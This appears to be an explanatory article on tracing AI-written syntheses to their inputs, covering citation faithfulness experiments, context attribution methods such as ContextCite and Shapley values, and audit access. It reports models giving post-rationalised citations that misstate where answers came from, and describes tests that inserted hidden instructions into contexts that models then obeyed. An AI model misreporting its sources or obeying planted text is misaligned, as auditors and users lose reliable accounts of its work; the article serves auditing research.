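# Tracing AI-Written Conclusions Back to Their Inputs

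## What it means to trace a conclusion to its inputs

Organisations use large language models, which are AI systems that generate text, to condense more material than their staff can comfortably read, such as answers to a public consultation, interview transcripts, scientific papers or web search results. The product is a synthesis, a text or finding that a model produces from several inputs. To trace a synthesis is to work back from one of its claims to the inputs behind it. An auditor, here meaning anyone who has to check the work without having done it, may need to do this to find out which evidence a conclusion depended on, or whether somebody's testimony was left out.

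An input can be "behind" a conclusion in several senses. It may support the claim, it may have changed what the model wrote, or a log may list it among the material the model received. When a careful person writes a summary, an input that fits one of these senses usually fits the others. With a language model, an input can easily fit one but not the others, and people then take evidence for one as evidence for another.

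### Five statements about a bridge

An invented example helps distinguish the meanings. A council closes a bridge to motor traffic, asks residents for comments and receives five statements.

| No. | Statement | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The ambulance for my father had to take the ring road and came late." | Ambulance delay |
| 2 | "Paramedics told us the closure adds ten minutes to their journeys." | Ambulance delay |
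| 3 | "Since the closure, lorries and sirens under my window wake me every night." | Noise |
| 4 | "Keep it closed. My children can finally cycle to school." | Support for the closure |
| 5 | "When will the library open on Saturdays again?" | Off topic |

The council gives all five to a model and asks for the main finding. The model answers: "The closure delays ambulances."

Most readers would immediately point to statements 1 and 2 by comparing the texts, but that comparison doesn't show how the model arrived at its sentence.

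### Support, influence and lineage

A source supports a claim if its text backs the claim, and it influenced the claim if changing or removing the source would have changed what the model wrote. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these as corroborative and contributive attribution, because researchers working on citations and researchers working on training data used "attribution" to mean quite different things.

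Worledge and colleagues list three common tests of support, which vary in strictness: the claim appears word for word in the source, fairly paraphrases something in it, or follows logically from it. "The closure delays ambulances" does not appear word for word in any of the five statements, but it follows fairly directly from statement 2. Statement 1 reports a single late ambulance, so a strict reader could object that it supports only "the closure delayed an ambulance". The same statements would support the original claim equally well if a different model or a council officer had written it.

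Influence does depend on the model. The formal definition in Worledge and colleagues covers training data only: it compares a model trained on everything with a model trained on everything except the source in question. In an appendix they carry the idea over to text in the prompt, by asking what the model would have written without it. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, made that question into a task of its own, context attribution, which gives each part of the input a score for how far it led the model to a given statement. The simplest such score, known as leave-one-out, removes one statement and measures how far the probability of the finding falls:

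effect of statement *i* = P(finding, given all statements) − P(finding, given all statements except *i*)

Lineage is a record of which data went into which processing step and what came out. Even a perfect record does not show what the data mean or what caused the output. In the bridge example, it might be a log entry containing the five statements, the council's instruction, the model version, the time and the answer. Archivists have their own standards for judging whether to trust such a log.

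Each of the three can occur without the others. Statements 1 and 2 overlap, and overlap alone can leave each statement supporting the finding but having little influence by itself. Suppose the model gives the finding a probability of 0.90 with all five statements, 0.88 without statement 1, 0.88 without statement 2, and 0.15 without both. Each ambulance statement then gets a leave-one-out score of only 0.02, although removing both lowers the probability by 0.75. An auditor who saw only the individual scores would conclude that the ambulance reports hardly mattered. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) warns that the usual shortcuts for estimating such scores can fail when pieces of the context interact in this way. Here, even exact leave-one-out scores would mislead, because the method removes only one statement at a time.

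A passage can influence a conclusion without supporting it when the model misreads the passage. For example, a model could take the sirens in statement 3 for ambulances stuck in traffic and base its finding partly on that. A check for support would miss statement 3, because it doesn't mention delay, but a check for influence would find it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider this a main reason to measure influence, since a person needs to see the misread passage to correct the error.

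The library question in statement 5 has lineage, because it went into the prompt and the log lists it, but the finding would probably have been the same without it. An input can also influence the finding without having lineage. If an officer typed "pay special attention to the emergency services" above the five statements and the system stored only the statements, the most influential line in the prompt would be missing from the record.

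### Context, weights and retrieval

So far the example has treated the five statements as the only possible source of the finding, but it could also have come from what the model learned in training. Both a model's weights and its context shape every answer. The weights are the numbers inside the model that training has adjusted, and they hold what it learned from its training text. The context is the text the model receives when it answers: the instruction, the question and any documents.

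Retrieval-augmented generation is a common design that joins the two. The system first fetches documents that match a question, and a model then answers from them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words each. One component turned the question and the passages into vectors, or lists of numbers, and picked the passages whose vectors best matched the question's. A language model then wrote the answer from the question and those passages. The method appealed partly because people could inspect the passages and replace them when the facts changed, which is hard to do with weights.

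The same experiments showed that inspecting the passages is not enough to trace an answer. On a set of real search questions, the system answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system that could only copy from passages would have scored zero. In another test, the model wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway. It relied on one document to start the title *The Sun Also Rises*, but its reliance on any particular document then faded. When Lewis and colleagues gave the opening words to a similar model without any documents, it completed the title from its weights.

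Later models also use information stored in their weights. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by whether the supplied text held enough information to answer them. When it did not, leading models of the time still answered 35 to 62% of the questions correctly. Memory does not explain all of these correct answers, because some remained after the researchers set aside questions that a model could answer with no documents. Incomplete text can evidently help a model answer correctly.

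A citation can support an answer without having helped to produce it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" and cites a retrieved document that contains the answer. The model's weights also hold the answer. The citation is correct because the document supports the answer, but it is faithful only if the model used the document to produce the answer. If the model answered from its weights and attached the document afterwards, the citation is post-rationalised. The text looks the same in both cases, so a reader needs an experiment to tell them apart.

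*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) offers some evidence that instructing a model to use only the documents can stop it from answering from its weights. A small model answered 83.7% of test runs correctly with no documents and 77.6% with them. When it was told to answer only from the context and given three true but off-topic passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs, although its weights clearly held many of the answers. The test covered only one small model and 37 distinct questions about well-known subjects. It also leaves open the case where the documents are on topic and agree with the weights, which is harder because a model would write the same sentence whether or not it followed the instruction.

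Existing tools do poorly in that case. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a manual page for the programming library pandas, confirming that a command works in version 1. If the model's weights already hold this fact, removing the page barely changes the answer, so the page scores near zero even though it fully supports the answer. They also trained models on some passages, withheld others, and adapted four attribution methods to identify which passages in the context the model had already learned. The best result was 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5. A low score can therefore mean either that the passage was irrelevant or that the model could produce the answer without it.

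A model could easily write "The closure delays ambulances" from its weights alone, since much has been written about road closures and emergency vehicles. An auditor with access to the model could test this by asking for the likely main complaint about a closed bridge without supplying any statements. If the model produced the same finding, statements 1 and 2 would still support it, but nobody could say that the finding depended on them. "The closure adds ten minutes" is easier to trace, because only statement 2 contains that figure and the model is very unlikely to have learned it for this bridge in training. Tracing works best on claims that are specific to their source, but a synthesis tends to leave such details out.

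### Precision, recall, F1 and kappa

Studies of tracing report their results in a few standard measures. Precision is the share of a method's picks that are right. Recall is the share of the right items that the method picked. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a tool is asked for the statements that support the ambulance finding, and a human reader has judged that statements 1 and 2 are the right ones. The tool picks 1, 2 and 3. Two of its three picks are right, so precision is 2/3. It found both of the right statements, so recall is 1. F1 is 2 × 2/3 × 1 ÷ (2/3 + 1), or 0.80. F1 is closer to the lower of precision and recall than a plain average is (0.83 here), so a tool cannot get a high F1 by picking everything or by picking only the single safest statement.

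In work on citations, "recall" often means the share of claims that have a correct citation. Worledge and colleagues call that coverage, and use "attribution recall" for the share of all relevant sources that the method found. If the council's report cited only statement 1, coverage would be perfect, since the report's one claim has a source. Attribution recall would be one half, and the resident who wrote statement 2 would care about that figure because it reflects the missing citation.

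All of these measures need a set of correct answers to compare against. People can judge whether an input supports a conclusion by reading both, but they can't tell by reading whether it influenced the conclusion. To establish influence, researchers have to rerun the model or control what it learned.

Where there is no key, researchers often compare two readers with each other, or a reader with a model, and report Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

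kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If one reader marks statements 1 and 2 out of five as being about ambulances and another marks 1, 2 and 3, they agree on four of the five, or 0.80. Given how often each says yes, chance alone would yield 0.48, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.48) ÷ (1 − 0.48), or about 0.62. Correcting for chance lowers the score most when a topic is rare. If two readers each mark 5 responses in 100 as being about ambulances and only one response is marked by both, they agree on 92% of the responses, but kappa is only about 0.16 because almost all of that agreement comes from both saying no.

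### What the auditor holds

Which of these questions an auditor can answer depends on what the auditor has in hand.

| In hand | What it allows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The output alone | Checking the finding against outside sources | Whether any resident said it |
| The inputs | Checking support, statement by statement | Whether the statements mattered to the model |
| Logs | Establishing lineage: what went in, when, under which instruction | Whether the statements mattered to the model |
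| The ability to rerun the model | Removing statements and comparing answers | What the weights contributed, except by inference |
| The weights | Examining the model's internal workings | What it was trained on |

Research on audits classifies access by how much of the model the auditor can inspect. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, where the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, from white-box access to the weights and everything computed from them, with degrees of grey-box access in between. It adds "outside-the-box" access to documentation, code and training data. The weights do not include the training data, so an auditor who wants to link an answer to the texts a model learned from needs access to both. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*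 (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes access to the model from information about it.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient* explains why auditors need more than black-box access. This is compatible with the argument in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. For a synthesis, though, the first obstacle may be that an auditor has to persuade two organisations to give access, because the council holds the statements and logs while the model's developer holds the weights and training data. The council's files are enough to check whether the statements support the synthesis.

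Limited access to a model causes the most trouble when measuring influence. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods using gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes inside the model) or attention (how strongly the model links one word to another) need the model's internals, which commercial models reached over the internet do not expose. Some services return the probability of each word, which is enough for *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) to score parts of a context. If a service returns only text, an auditor can estimate probabilities by asking the same thing many times and counting the responses. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) does this with up to 16 samples for each passage and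 finds that the estimates rank passages much as the true probabilities do. The easiest method is to ask the model which statements it used. Rezaee and colleagues reject this as circular because the explanation comes from the same process the auditor wants to check, and it can be plausible but wrong.

Five statements can be present or absent in 32 combinations, few enough for anyone to rerun the model on each. Thirty statements give more than a billion, so for a real consultation every method has to sample or take shortcuts. Answers also vary between identical runs. Fasolino sent identical prompts twice, at a setting meant to keep variation low, and got the same answer word for word in 88.4% of cases. An auditor who removes statement 1 and sees a different sentence therefore needs to know how often the sentence changes when nothing is removed. Charnock and colleagues stress that independent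 replication needs continued access to a model after newer versions have replaced it. If the developer has withdrawn the version that the council used, a rerun tests a different model, and the only evidence of the original run is the statements, the finding and whatever the council logged.

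## Planted phrases: do models cite the sources they used?

Many systems attach source numbers to their own sentences. The council's model, for example, might have written "The closure delays ambulances [1][2]". An auditor still has to trace the conclusion, because a citation can be correct, meaning the source supports the sentence, without being faithful, meaning the model used that source to write it. Several researchers have tested for this difference by altering the documents and checking how the citations are affected.

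### The definition of a faithful citation

Wallat and colleagues treat a citation as a pair: a statement *s*, meaning the words that carry the source number, and a document *a*. Models often attach the number to just a word or two, so the definition separates the statement from the claim *c* that it expresses. When someone asks who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the statement may be only "Carl Weathers", but the claim is that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The citation is faithful if

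- *a* is one of the documents that the system retrieved,
- *a* supports *c*, and
- *a* had a causal effect on *c*.

Wallat and colleagues derived two testable predictions from the causal condition for a faithful citation. First, if someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either write something different or reach the same words by another route, such as a second document or its weights. Second, if someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citations should stay the same too. They tested only the second prediction. They thought testing the first would require more insight into a model's internal workings than current methods provide.

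### Copying a phrase into the wrong document

The experiment used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents and cite them. The questions came from a set of 1,444 real search queries, and the system supplied five short Wikipedia passages for each question. Command R+ first predicts which passages are relevant and which it will cite. It then drafts an answer without citations and writes a second version with them.

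Command R+ answered the question about Apollo Creed with "Carl Weathers" and cited passages 1 and 2. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of an unrelated passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. They asked the question again, with the altered passage in the context, to see whether the model would cite it. The new answer cited passages 1, 2 and the Nixon passage.

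Wallat and colleagues planted phrases in three kinds of passage. They kept only cases where the new answer repeated the original phrase, because a changed answer leaves no matching citation to compare. This excluded 938 of 2,875 cases, about a third.

| Where the phrase went | Cases built | Answer repeated the phrase | Model cited the altered passage | Share of repeated answers | Share of all cases built |
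|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random passage, retrieved for another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |
| A passage the model had rated relevant but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
| A passage the model had cited for a different phrase | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |

The test would fail if the altered passages contained the claim, since citing them would then be reasonable. To check this, the researchers took the cases in which the model had cited an altered passage and gave it only that passage. The model produced the original phrase in 14 to 21% of these cases, compared with 30 to 43% when given passages it had originally cited. The researchers had expected a rate near zero for the altered passages and a much higher one for the original passages. The gap suggests that most altered passages did not contain the claim, but the low rate for the original passages also shows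 that the model's answers were unstable. A model that often omits a phrase even when given the right source is hard to test by comparing two runs.

### What the 57% counts

The 57% in the paper's abstract ("up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness") is the rate at which Command R+ cited a passage that researchers had altered to attract a citation, in the condition where this worked most often. With random passages, the rate was 12%. The abstract is easy to read as describing the citations Command R+ gives in normal use, which the experiment did not measure. The 57% also excludes the 226 cases in that condition where the answer changed. If the model cited the altered passage in none of them, the rate over all cases would be 39%.

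Another problem is that the experiment counts how often a model adds a new bad citation, which can't be converted into the share of its existing citations that are bad. In the Carl Weathers example, the model kept its citations to passages 1 and 2 and added one that is plainly wrong, but the original two may have been perfectly faithful. The experiment does show that a few copied words can be enough for a model built for citing to cite a passage. An auditor should take that seriously but shouldn't attach the 57% figure to it.

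### A repeat with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and added the comparison that the original lacked. Editing a context can change the citations for reasons unrelated to the planted words, so they also ran the same context without those words and subtracted:

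attributable rate = P(cites the passage, phrase planted) − P(cites the passage, phrase absent)

From each cited sentence, they took the four consecutive words with the most letters and appended them to another passage. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the altered passage only by dropping its original citation. One answer correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the passage about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger passage was still there.

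Khan and Bhuyan also dropped the rule of keeping only answers that repeat the phrase. Even with nothing planted, the four words reappeared in 60 to 74% of answers because the model had written them before. They instead looked for the sentence in the new answer that best matched the old one and recorded which passage it cited.

| Question set | Source of passages | Phrase added to an uncited passage | Phrase added to a passage from another question |
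|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Wikipedia | 14.0% (52 of 371) | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 9.1% (29 of 319) | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 14.8% (64 of 433) | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 2.9% (25 of 864) | 2.1% |

For the uncited passages, the control rate is zero by design. Removing the four words restores the original prompt exactly, and with randomness turned off the model repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage. For passages from another question, the control rate had to be measured. Without any bait, the models cited the foreign passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases, so the control made little difference in these two conditions.

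For passages that the model had already cited for another sentence, the rate depends heavily on how citations are counted. The altered passage appears somewhere among the new answer's citations in 79 to 90% of cases. But the original answer had cited every one of those passages, so the control rate is 100%, and planting the phrase lowered it. Counting only citations on the matching sentence gives 10.6 to 19.7%. Wallat and colleagues describe counting only citations for the chosen phrase, so citations elsewhere in the answer did not necessarily inflate their 55%.

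The two experiments agree fairly well on random passages, with 12% for Command R+ and 10.8% for Qwen on questions from the same source, but they differ widely on relevant passages, at 57% and 14%. The discarded cases don't explain this gap, since counting all of them would still leave 39%. One likely reason is that the Command R+ test used only passages the model had rated relevant, whereas Khan and Bhuyan used any retrieved passage that the answer had not cited. The one-citation rule may also have lowered the Qwen figure, though it should then have lowered the figure for random passages too. The low figure for web pages is another reason not to treat any of these rates as a fixed property of a model.

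### Training for correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan mainly wanted to know whether training a model to search also teaches it to cite faithfully. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other researchers had built from the same model by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model produces many attempts and an automatic check rewards the good ones. Their reward depended mostly on whether the final answer was correct, and not at all on the citations.

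Search-R1 and ReSearch differed from the original model by −1.6 to +4.3 percentage points across the four question sets, and none of the differences was statistically significant. R-Search did slightly worse on all four, but only the 3.0-point difference on RAGTruth was significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers used random passages or a looser count.

The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points, which is large relative to the starting rate of 14%. For Search-R1 on NQ, the 95% interval runs from −6.9 to +4.2 points, so training could have nearly halved the rate. The researchers also switched off the agents' searching and gave every model the same five passages. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how the agents cite when they choose their own sources. The result rules out little beyond a large improvement under those conditions.

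### Swapping activations inside Llama

Planting experiments look only at a model's inputs and outputs. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the internals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find what triggers a citation. Their method, activation patching, works on activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes a text. Unlike the model's weights, activations change with every prompt.

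Each example has two versions. In one, the model receives "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and the question "What is the capital of Uganda?" In the other, the question is the same but the document is an irrelevant sentence of similar form. The prompt tells the model to cite the document only if it used it. Just after the answer word, the model either opens a bracket to start a citation or ends the sentence with a full stop, and the researchers measured how strongly it preferred the bracket. They then copied activations from one run into the other, one location at a time, and scored the effect:

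score = (preference after the swap − preference with the irrelevant document) ÷ (preference with the relevant document − preference with the irrelevant document)

Suppose the preference is +4 with the Kampala document and −2 with the irrelevant one. Copying one set of activations from the Kampala run into the other run raises the preference from −2 to +1. The score is then (1 + 2) ÷ (4 + 2), or 0.5, so those activations account for half of the difference between citing and not citing.

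The most informative location was the word "Uganda" in the question. Although the question is identical in both runs, swapping the activations at that word was enough to restore or break the citation. van Dort and Heuss infer that the model marks the name if it has already appeared in the document, and passes the mark on through later layers. Many components then contribute to citing. Corrupting one of them, in layer 15, removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but no single component could restore it. The activations at the answer word, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive, although one would expect them to be if citing depended on having taken the answer from the document.

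The researchers could also make the model cite more or less often. Increasing the strength of the components they had found by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly affected whether the answers were correct. Across the whole question set, though, it produced more wrong citations as well as more right ones, which fits the idea that the components control how readily the model cites. On 6,808 questions that needed several documents, strengthening the same components raised the number with both a correct answer and exactly the right citations from 4 to 124, which is still under 2%.

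The experiment's design limits what we can conclude from the name matching. The questions asked for single facts, and the patching used one document at a time and only examples that followed a common template. The irrelevant documents were randomly chosen sentences, so most would have been about other subjects. Checking whether a document mentions Uganda is then nearly always enough to tell whether it is useful, and a model has little need to check more carefully. A document like "Uganda borders Kenya" would have been a harder test, because it mentions the right country but doesn't contain the fact the question asks for. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model produces the answer itself. They suggest that citing runs in parallel with answering, but they would need to map and compare both processes to show this.

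### Does a moved citation mean the answer came from memory?

All three experiments suggest that models choose citations by shallow matching of words or names. Wallat and colleagues also take a citation to a planted passage as a sign that the model answered from its weights and post-rationalised the citation, but this doesn't follow, because the model could have taken the answer from the Heath Ledger passage and only then chosen a source number by matching words. The citation to the cartoon would then be wrong, but the answer would have come from the context, and the original citation to the Ledger passage would have met the definition of faithfulness.

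Khan and Bhuyan also raise the possibility that a model citing a passage with a planted phrase may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. In their example, the cartoon summary mentions the Joker and now ends with "Heath Ledger plays the", so a hurried human reader might accept it as a source. This would also help explain why planting works better in relevant passages than in random ones. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this explanation fits.

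To test whether a model is answering from memory, an experiment has to change the information in the passages, which the Command R+ experiment did not do. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran such a test on five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and on Llama-3.1-8B. They found a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. A model that gives the false number took it from the passages, while one that repeats the original is answering from its weights. When the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, one model wrote 1967 and cited them, so its citation was faithful even though the claim was false. When the passages dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the same model wrote the correct year, 1037, but still cited them.

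Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers that the test could classify came from memory, depending on the model. The figure was 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, the model that Khan and Bhuyan used. Answers from memory carried citations about as often as the others did, and all 35 of Qwen2.5-7B's answers from memory had them. So post-rationalised citations exist, and they would have looked correct if the passages had not been edited.

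Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the edited passage for 191 of those. Having an answer in its weights evidently did not mean that the model would use it. A moved citation on a well-known question is therefore weak evidence of where the answer came from. None of these studies planted a phrase and edited a fact for the same claims, so they don't show how often the two failures coincide.

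The rate of answering from memory is uncertain because it depends on how implausible the false number is. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by only two to five years, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell to 4.6%, and with shifts of 120 to 200 years it rose to 16.3%. A model that doesn't repeat an absurd date may have read the passage and rejected the date as implausible. The researchers' first attempt gave a rate of 18.7% because they had edited the passages but left the true year visible in some titles. The error in the "cited elsewhere" result also came from not checking what an edit had left in place.

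Automatic support checkers did no better than chance at identifying which answers came from memory. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the model picking a passage that agrees with its answer when it works from memory. That is convincing for ordinary use, but it can't fully explain this result, since the edited passages never contained the number that the model had written from memory. A person comparing 1037 with 1866 would have seen the mismatch, so the failure is partly due to the checkers.

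### Larger models

The largest model in any of these experiments, Command R+, is no longer a leading one, and the others have at most 14 billion parameters. Within the Qwen family, the rate from memory rose with size, from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest, so much larger models might do worse. Abbas and colleagues did not test that. Size is clearly not the only factor, because Llama-3.1-8B had a higher rate than a Qwen model almost twice its size.

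In *Citation Failure*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) tested larger models for citation correctness. They gave the models about 20 documents and measured how much of the necessary evidence the models cited when they answered correctly. GPT-5.2 cited all of it when one document was enough. On a set of questions that required combining several documents, GPT-5.2 cited 87% and Llama-3.1-8B cited 54%. The test measures whether the cited documents support the answer. Models had to cite the relevant documents even if they already held the information in their weights, so a post-rationalised citation could receive full marks.

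The closest evidence on influence in larger models comes from web search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, working without tools, answered an average of 26% of the questions in an established search test correctly at least once in four attempts. More than half of the search queries examined started from ideas in the model's own reasoning rather than from anything it had retrieved. But when the researchers removed every document that supported the right answer and let the models search the rest, the average fell to 6%. If the models had simply answered from memory and cited whatever they found, their scores should have fallen less. Memory seems to guide their searches, but the experiment didn't examine citations.

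A planting test is technically possible on a commercial model, since the tester only needs to supply the documents and read the answer. Khan and Bhuyan ran theirs on free hardware. Editing facts in the documents requires no further access, although larger models may detect the changes. Qwen2.5-14B flagged a problem with the altered source in 140 cases, about a quarter of its total, versus one case for the 7-billion-parameter version. When asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, the larger model gave the planted year, 2029, with a citation, but added that the dates "seem unusually high".

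## ContextCite: removing parts of the input to measure their influence

The planting and editing experiments changed one passage at a time to test a citation that the model had already written. An auditor often starts with one sentence and a hundred inputs, and doesn't know which of them to change. Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed ContextCite for that situation. It deletes random parts of the context, measures how each deletion changes the probability that the model writes the sentence, and estimates from these changes how much each part contributed, without using the model's own citations.

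### The algorithm

The auditor first splits the context into parts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly used sentences, but a part can be a word, a paragraph or a whole document. For the bridge consultation, the natural choice is one part per resident. The steps are then:

1. Toss a coin for each part to decide whether to keep or delete it. Write *xᵢ* = 1 if part *i* stays and *xᵢ* = 0 if it goes.
2. Give the model the remaining parts and the original question, and compute the probability *p* of the original answer. The model doesn't write a new answer. It computes how likely each word of the old one would have been, and the product of those probabilities is *p*.
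3. Convert *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, which makes them awkward to fit with a straight line, but log-odds have no limits.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 at least 32 times.
5. Fit a linear model to the results and take the coefficient *wᵢ* as the score of part *i*:

predicted log-odds = *b* + *w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂* + … + *w_d x_d*

The fitting method, known as LASSO, chooses the coefficients that minimise

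sum of (actual log-odds − predicted log-odds)² + λ × (|*w₁*| + |*w₂*| + … + |*w_d*|)

The second term penalises nonzero coefficients, so the fit sets most of them to exactly zero. This suits the task because a generated sentence usually depends on only a few parts of the context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a part as relevant if deleting it changed the probability of the sentence at least twofold, and they found few relevant parts even in long contexts. When *k* of *d* parts matter, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to *k* × log *d*, so a much longer context needs only a few more runs. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would have needed 98. The 32 runs take about 32 times as much computation as the original answer, but they can run in parallel, and they provide scores for every sentence in the answer.

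The tests used factual questions and short news summaries. But a finding such as "most residents oppose the closure" may depend on hundreds of statements, in which case *k* is no longer small and most of the saving disappears.

To score one sentence of a longer answer, ContextCite computes the probability of that sentence given everything the model wrote before it. This hides the influence that the context has through earlier sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of an answer that first states that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. The birth year in the context gets a high score for the first sentence but perhaps none for the second, because the second follows from the first, which stays in place when parts of the context are removed. If a council's report read "The closure delays ambulances. Patients are therefore at risk", the second sentence would have the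 same problem, and it is the one that readers would most want to trace. An auditor would have to link it to the first sentence by hand and then score the first sentence.

Deletion can also change what the remaining text means. If one sentence says John is in Boston, the next says Charlie is in New York, and a third says "he" often travels, deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. Deleting whole statements avoids most of these changes in meaning.

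### Testing the scores

Researchers check such scores in two standard ways. The top-*k* log-probability drop measures what happens when someone deletes the *k* parts with the highest scores:

top-*k* drop = ln P(answer, full context) − ln P(answer, context without the top *k* parts)

A larger drop means the method found parts that mattered more. No method can score higher than leave-one-out on this test at *k* = 1, because leave-one-out ranks the parts by this drop.

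The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, takes all the parts into account. The tester deletes random subsets, adds up the scores of the parts that remain each time, and compares the sums with the actual probabilities:

LDS = rank correlation between (sum of the remaining parts' scores) and (actual probability of the answer)

The LDS is 1 if both put the deletions in the same order, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

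Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran both checks on questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that combine several documents, and news summaries, with up to 1,000 examples of each. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and methods based on attention, gradients and text similarity. Summing attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so a good result on one model is weak evidence about another. A smaller test on Llama-3-70B also favoured ContextCite.

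Both checks judge a method by deleting parts of the input, which is also how ContextCite works. Hidden instructions provide a more independent test, because the experimenter knows which part caused the answer. The researchers inserted sentences such as an order to change the subject or refuse the request, and kept the cases where the model obeyed. ContextCite gave the inserted sentence the highest score in 90 of 91 cases on Llama-3-8B, and in 85 to 90% of cases in two smaller sets on Phi-3-mini. Finding such instructions matters in a public consultation, because anyone can submit text that contains them. One of the recorded failures seems to have been correct. Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake in New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire instead of the inserted text. The model refused that topic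 even when the inserted text was absent.

### Two residents, one complaint

Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspected that the linear model would fail when several parts contain the same information. The two ambulance statements show why. Change one number from the earlier example, so that the model more often guesses the finding from its weights, and assume that the other three statements have no effect:

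| Ambulance statements in the context | Probability of "The closure delays ambulances" |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 |
| Either one | 0.88 |
| Neither | 0.30 |

Leave-one-out again gives each statement 0.02. The scores add up to 0.04, although the two statements together raise the probability by 0.60.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Applied to a context, it adds the statements one at a time, notes how much each one raises the probability when it arrives, and averages over all possible orders. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, give the formula, which here becomes

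score of *i* = sum over all sets *S* without *i* of [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [P(finding, *S* and *i*) − P(finding, *S*)]

where |*S*| is the number of statements in *S* and *n* the total number. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the statements in *S* arrive before *i*. With two statements there are two orders:

| Order of arrival | Statement 1 adds | Statement 2 adds |
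|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| 2, then 1 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Each statement now gets 0.30, and the scores add up to the full 0.60.

ContextCite comes closer to the Shapley value than to leave-one-out here, because a quarter of its random deletions remove both statements. If it sampled all combinations equally and applied no penalty, each statement would get a coefficient of 1.52 in log-odds. But the fitted line would mispredict individual deletions. It would predict probabilities of 0.95 with both statements, 0.79 with one and 0.45 with neither, so an auditor would expect losing one statement to matter far more than it does.

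Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest setting aside a few deletions and computing the LDS on them to check whether the scores are reliable. In the bridge example, this check would miss that leave-one-out understates the joint effect by a factor of 15. Leave-one-out, the Shapley value and ContextCite all put the deletions in the correct order (neither, one, both), so all three get a perfect LDS. The top-*k* drop is more informative, since deleting one ambulance statement gives a drop of 0.02 and deleting both gives 1.10. An auditor could also compare the predicted probabilities with the actual ones.

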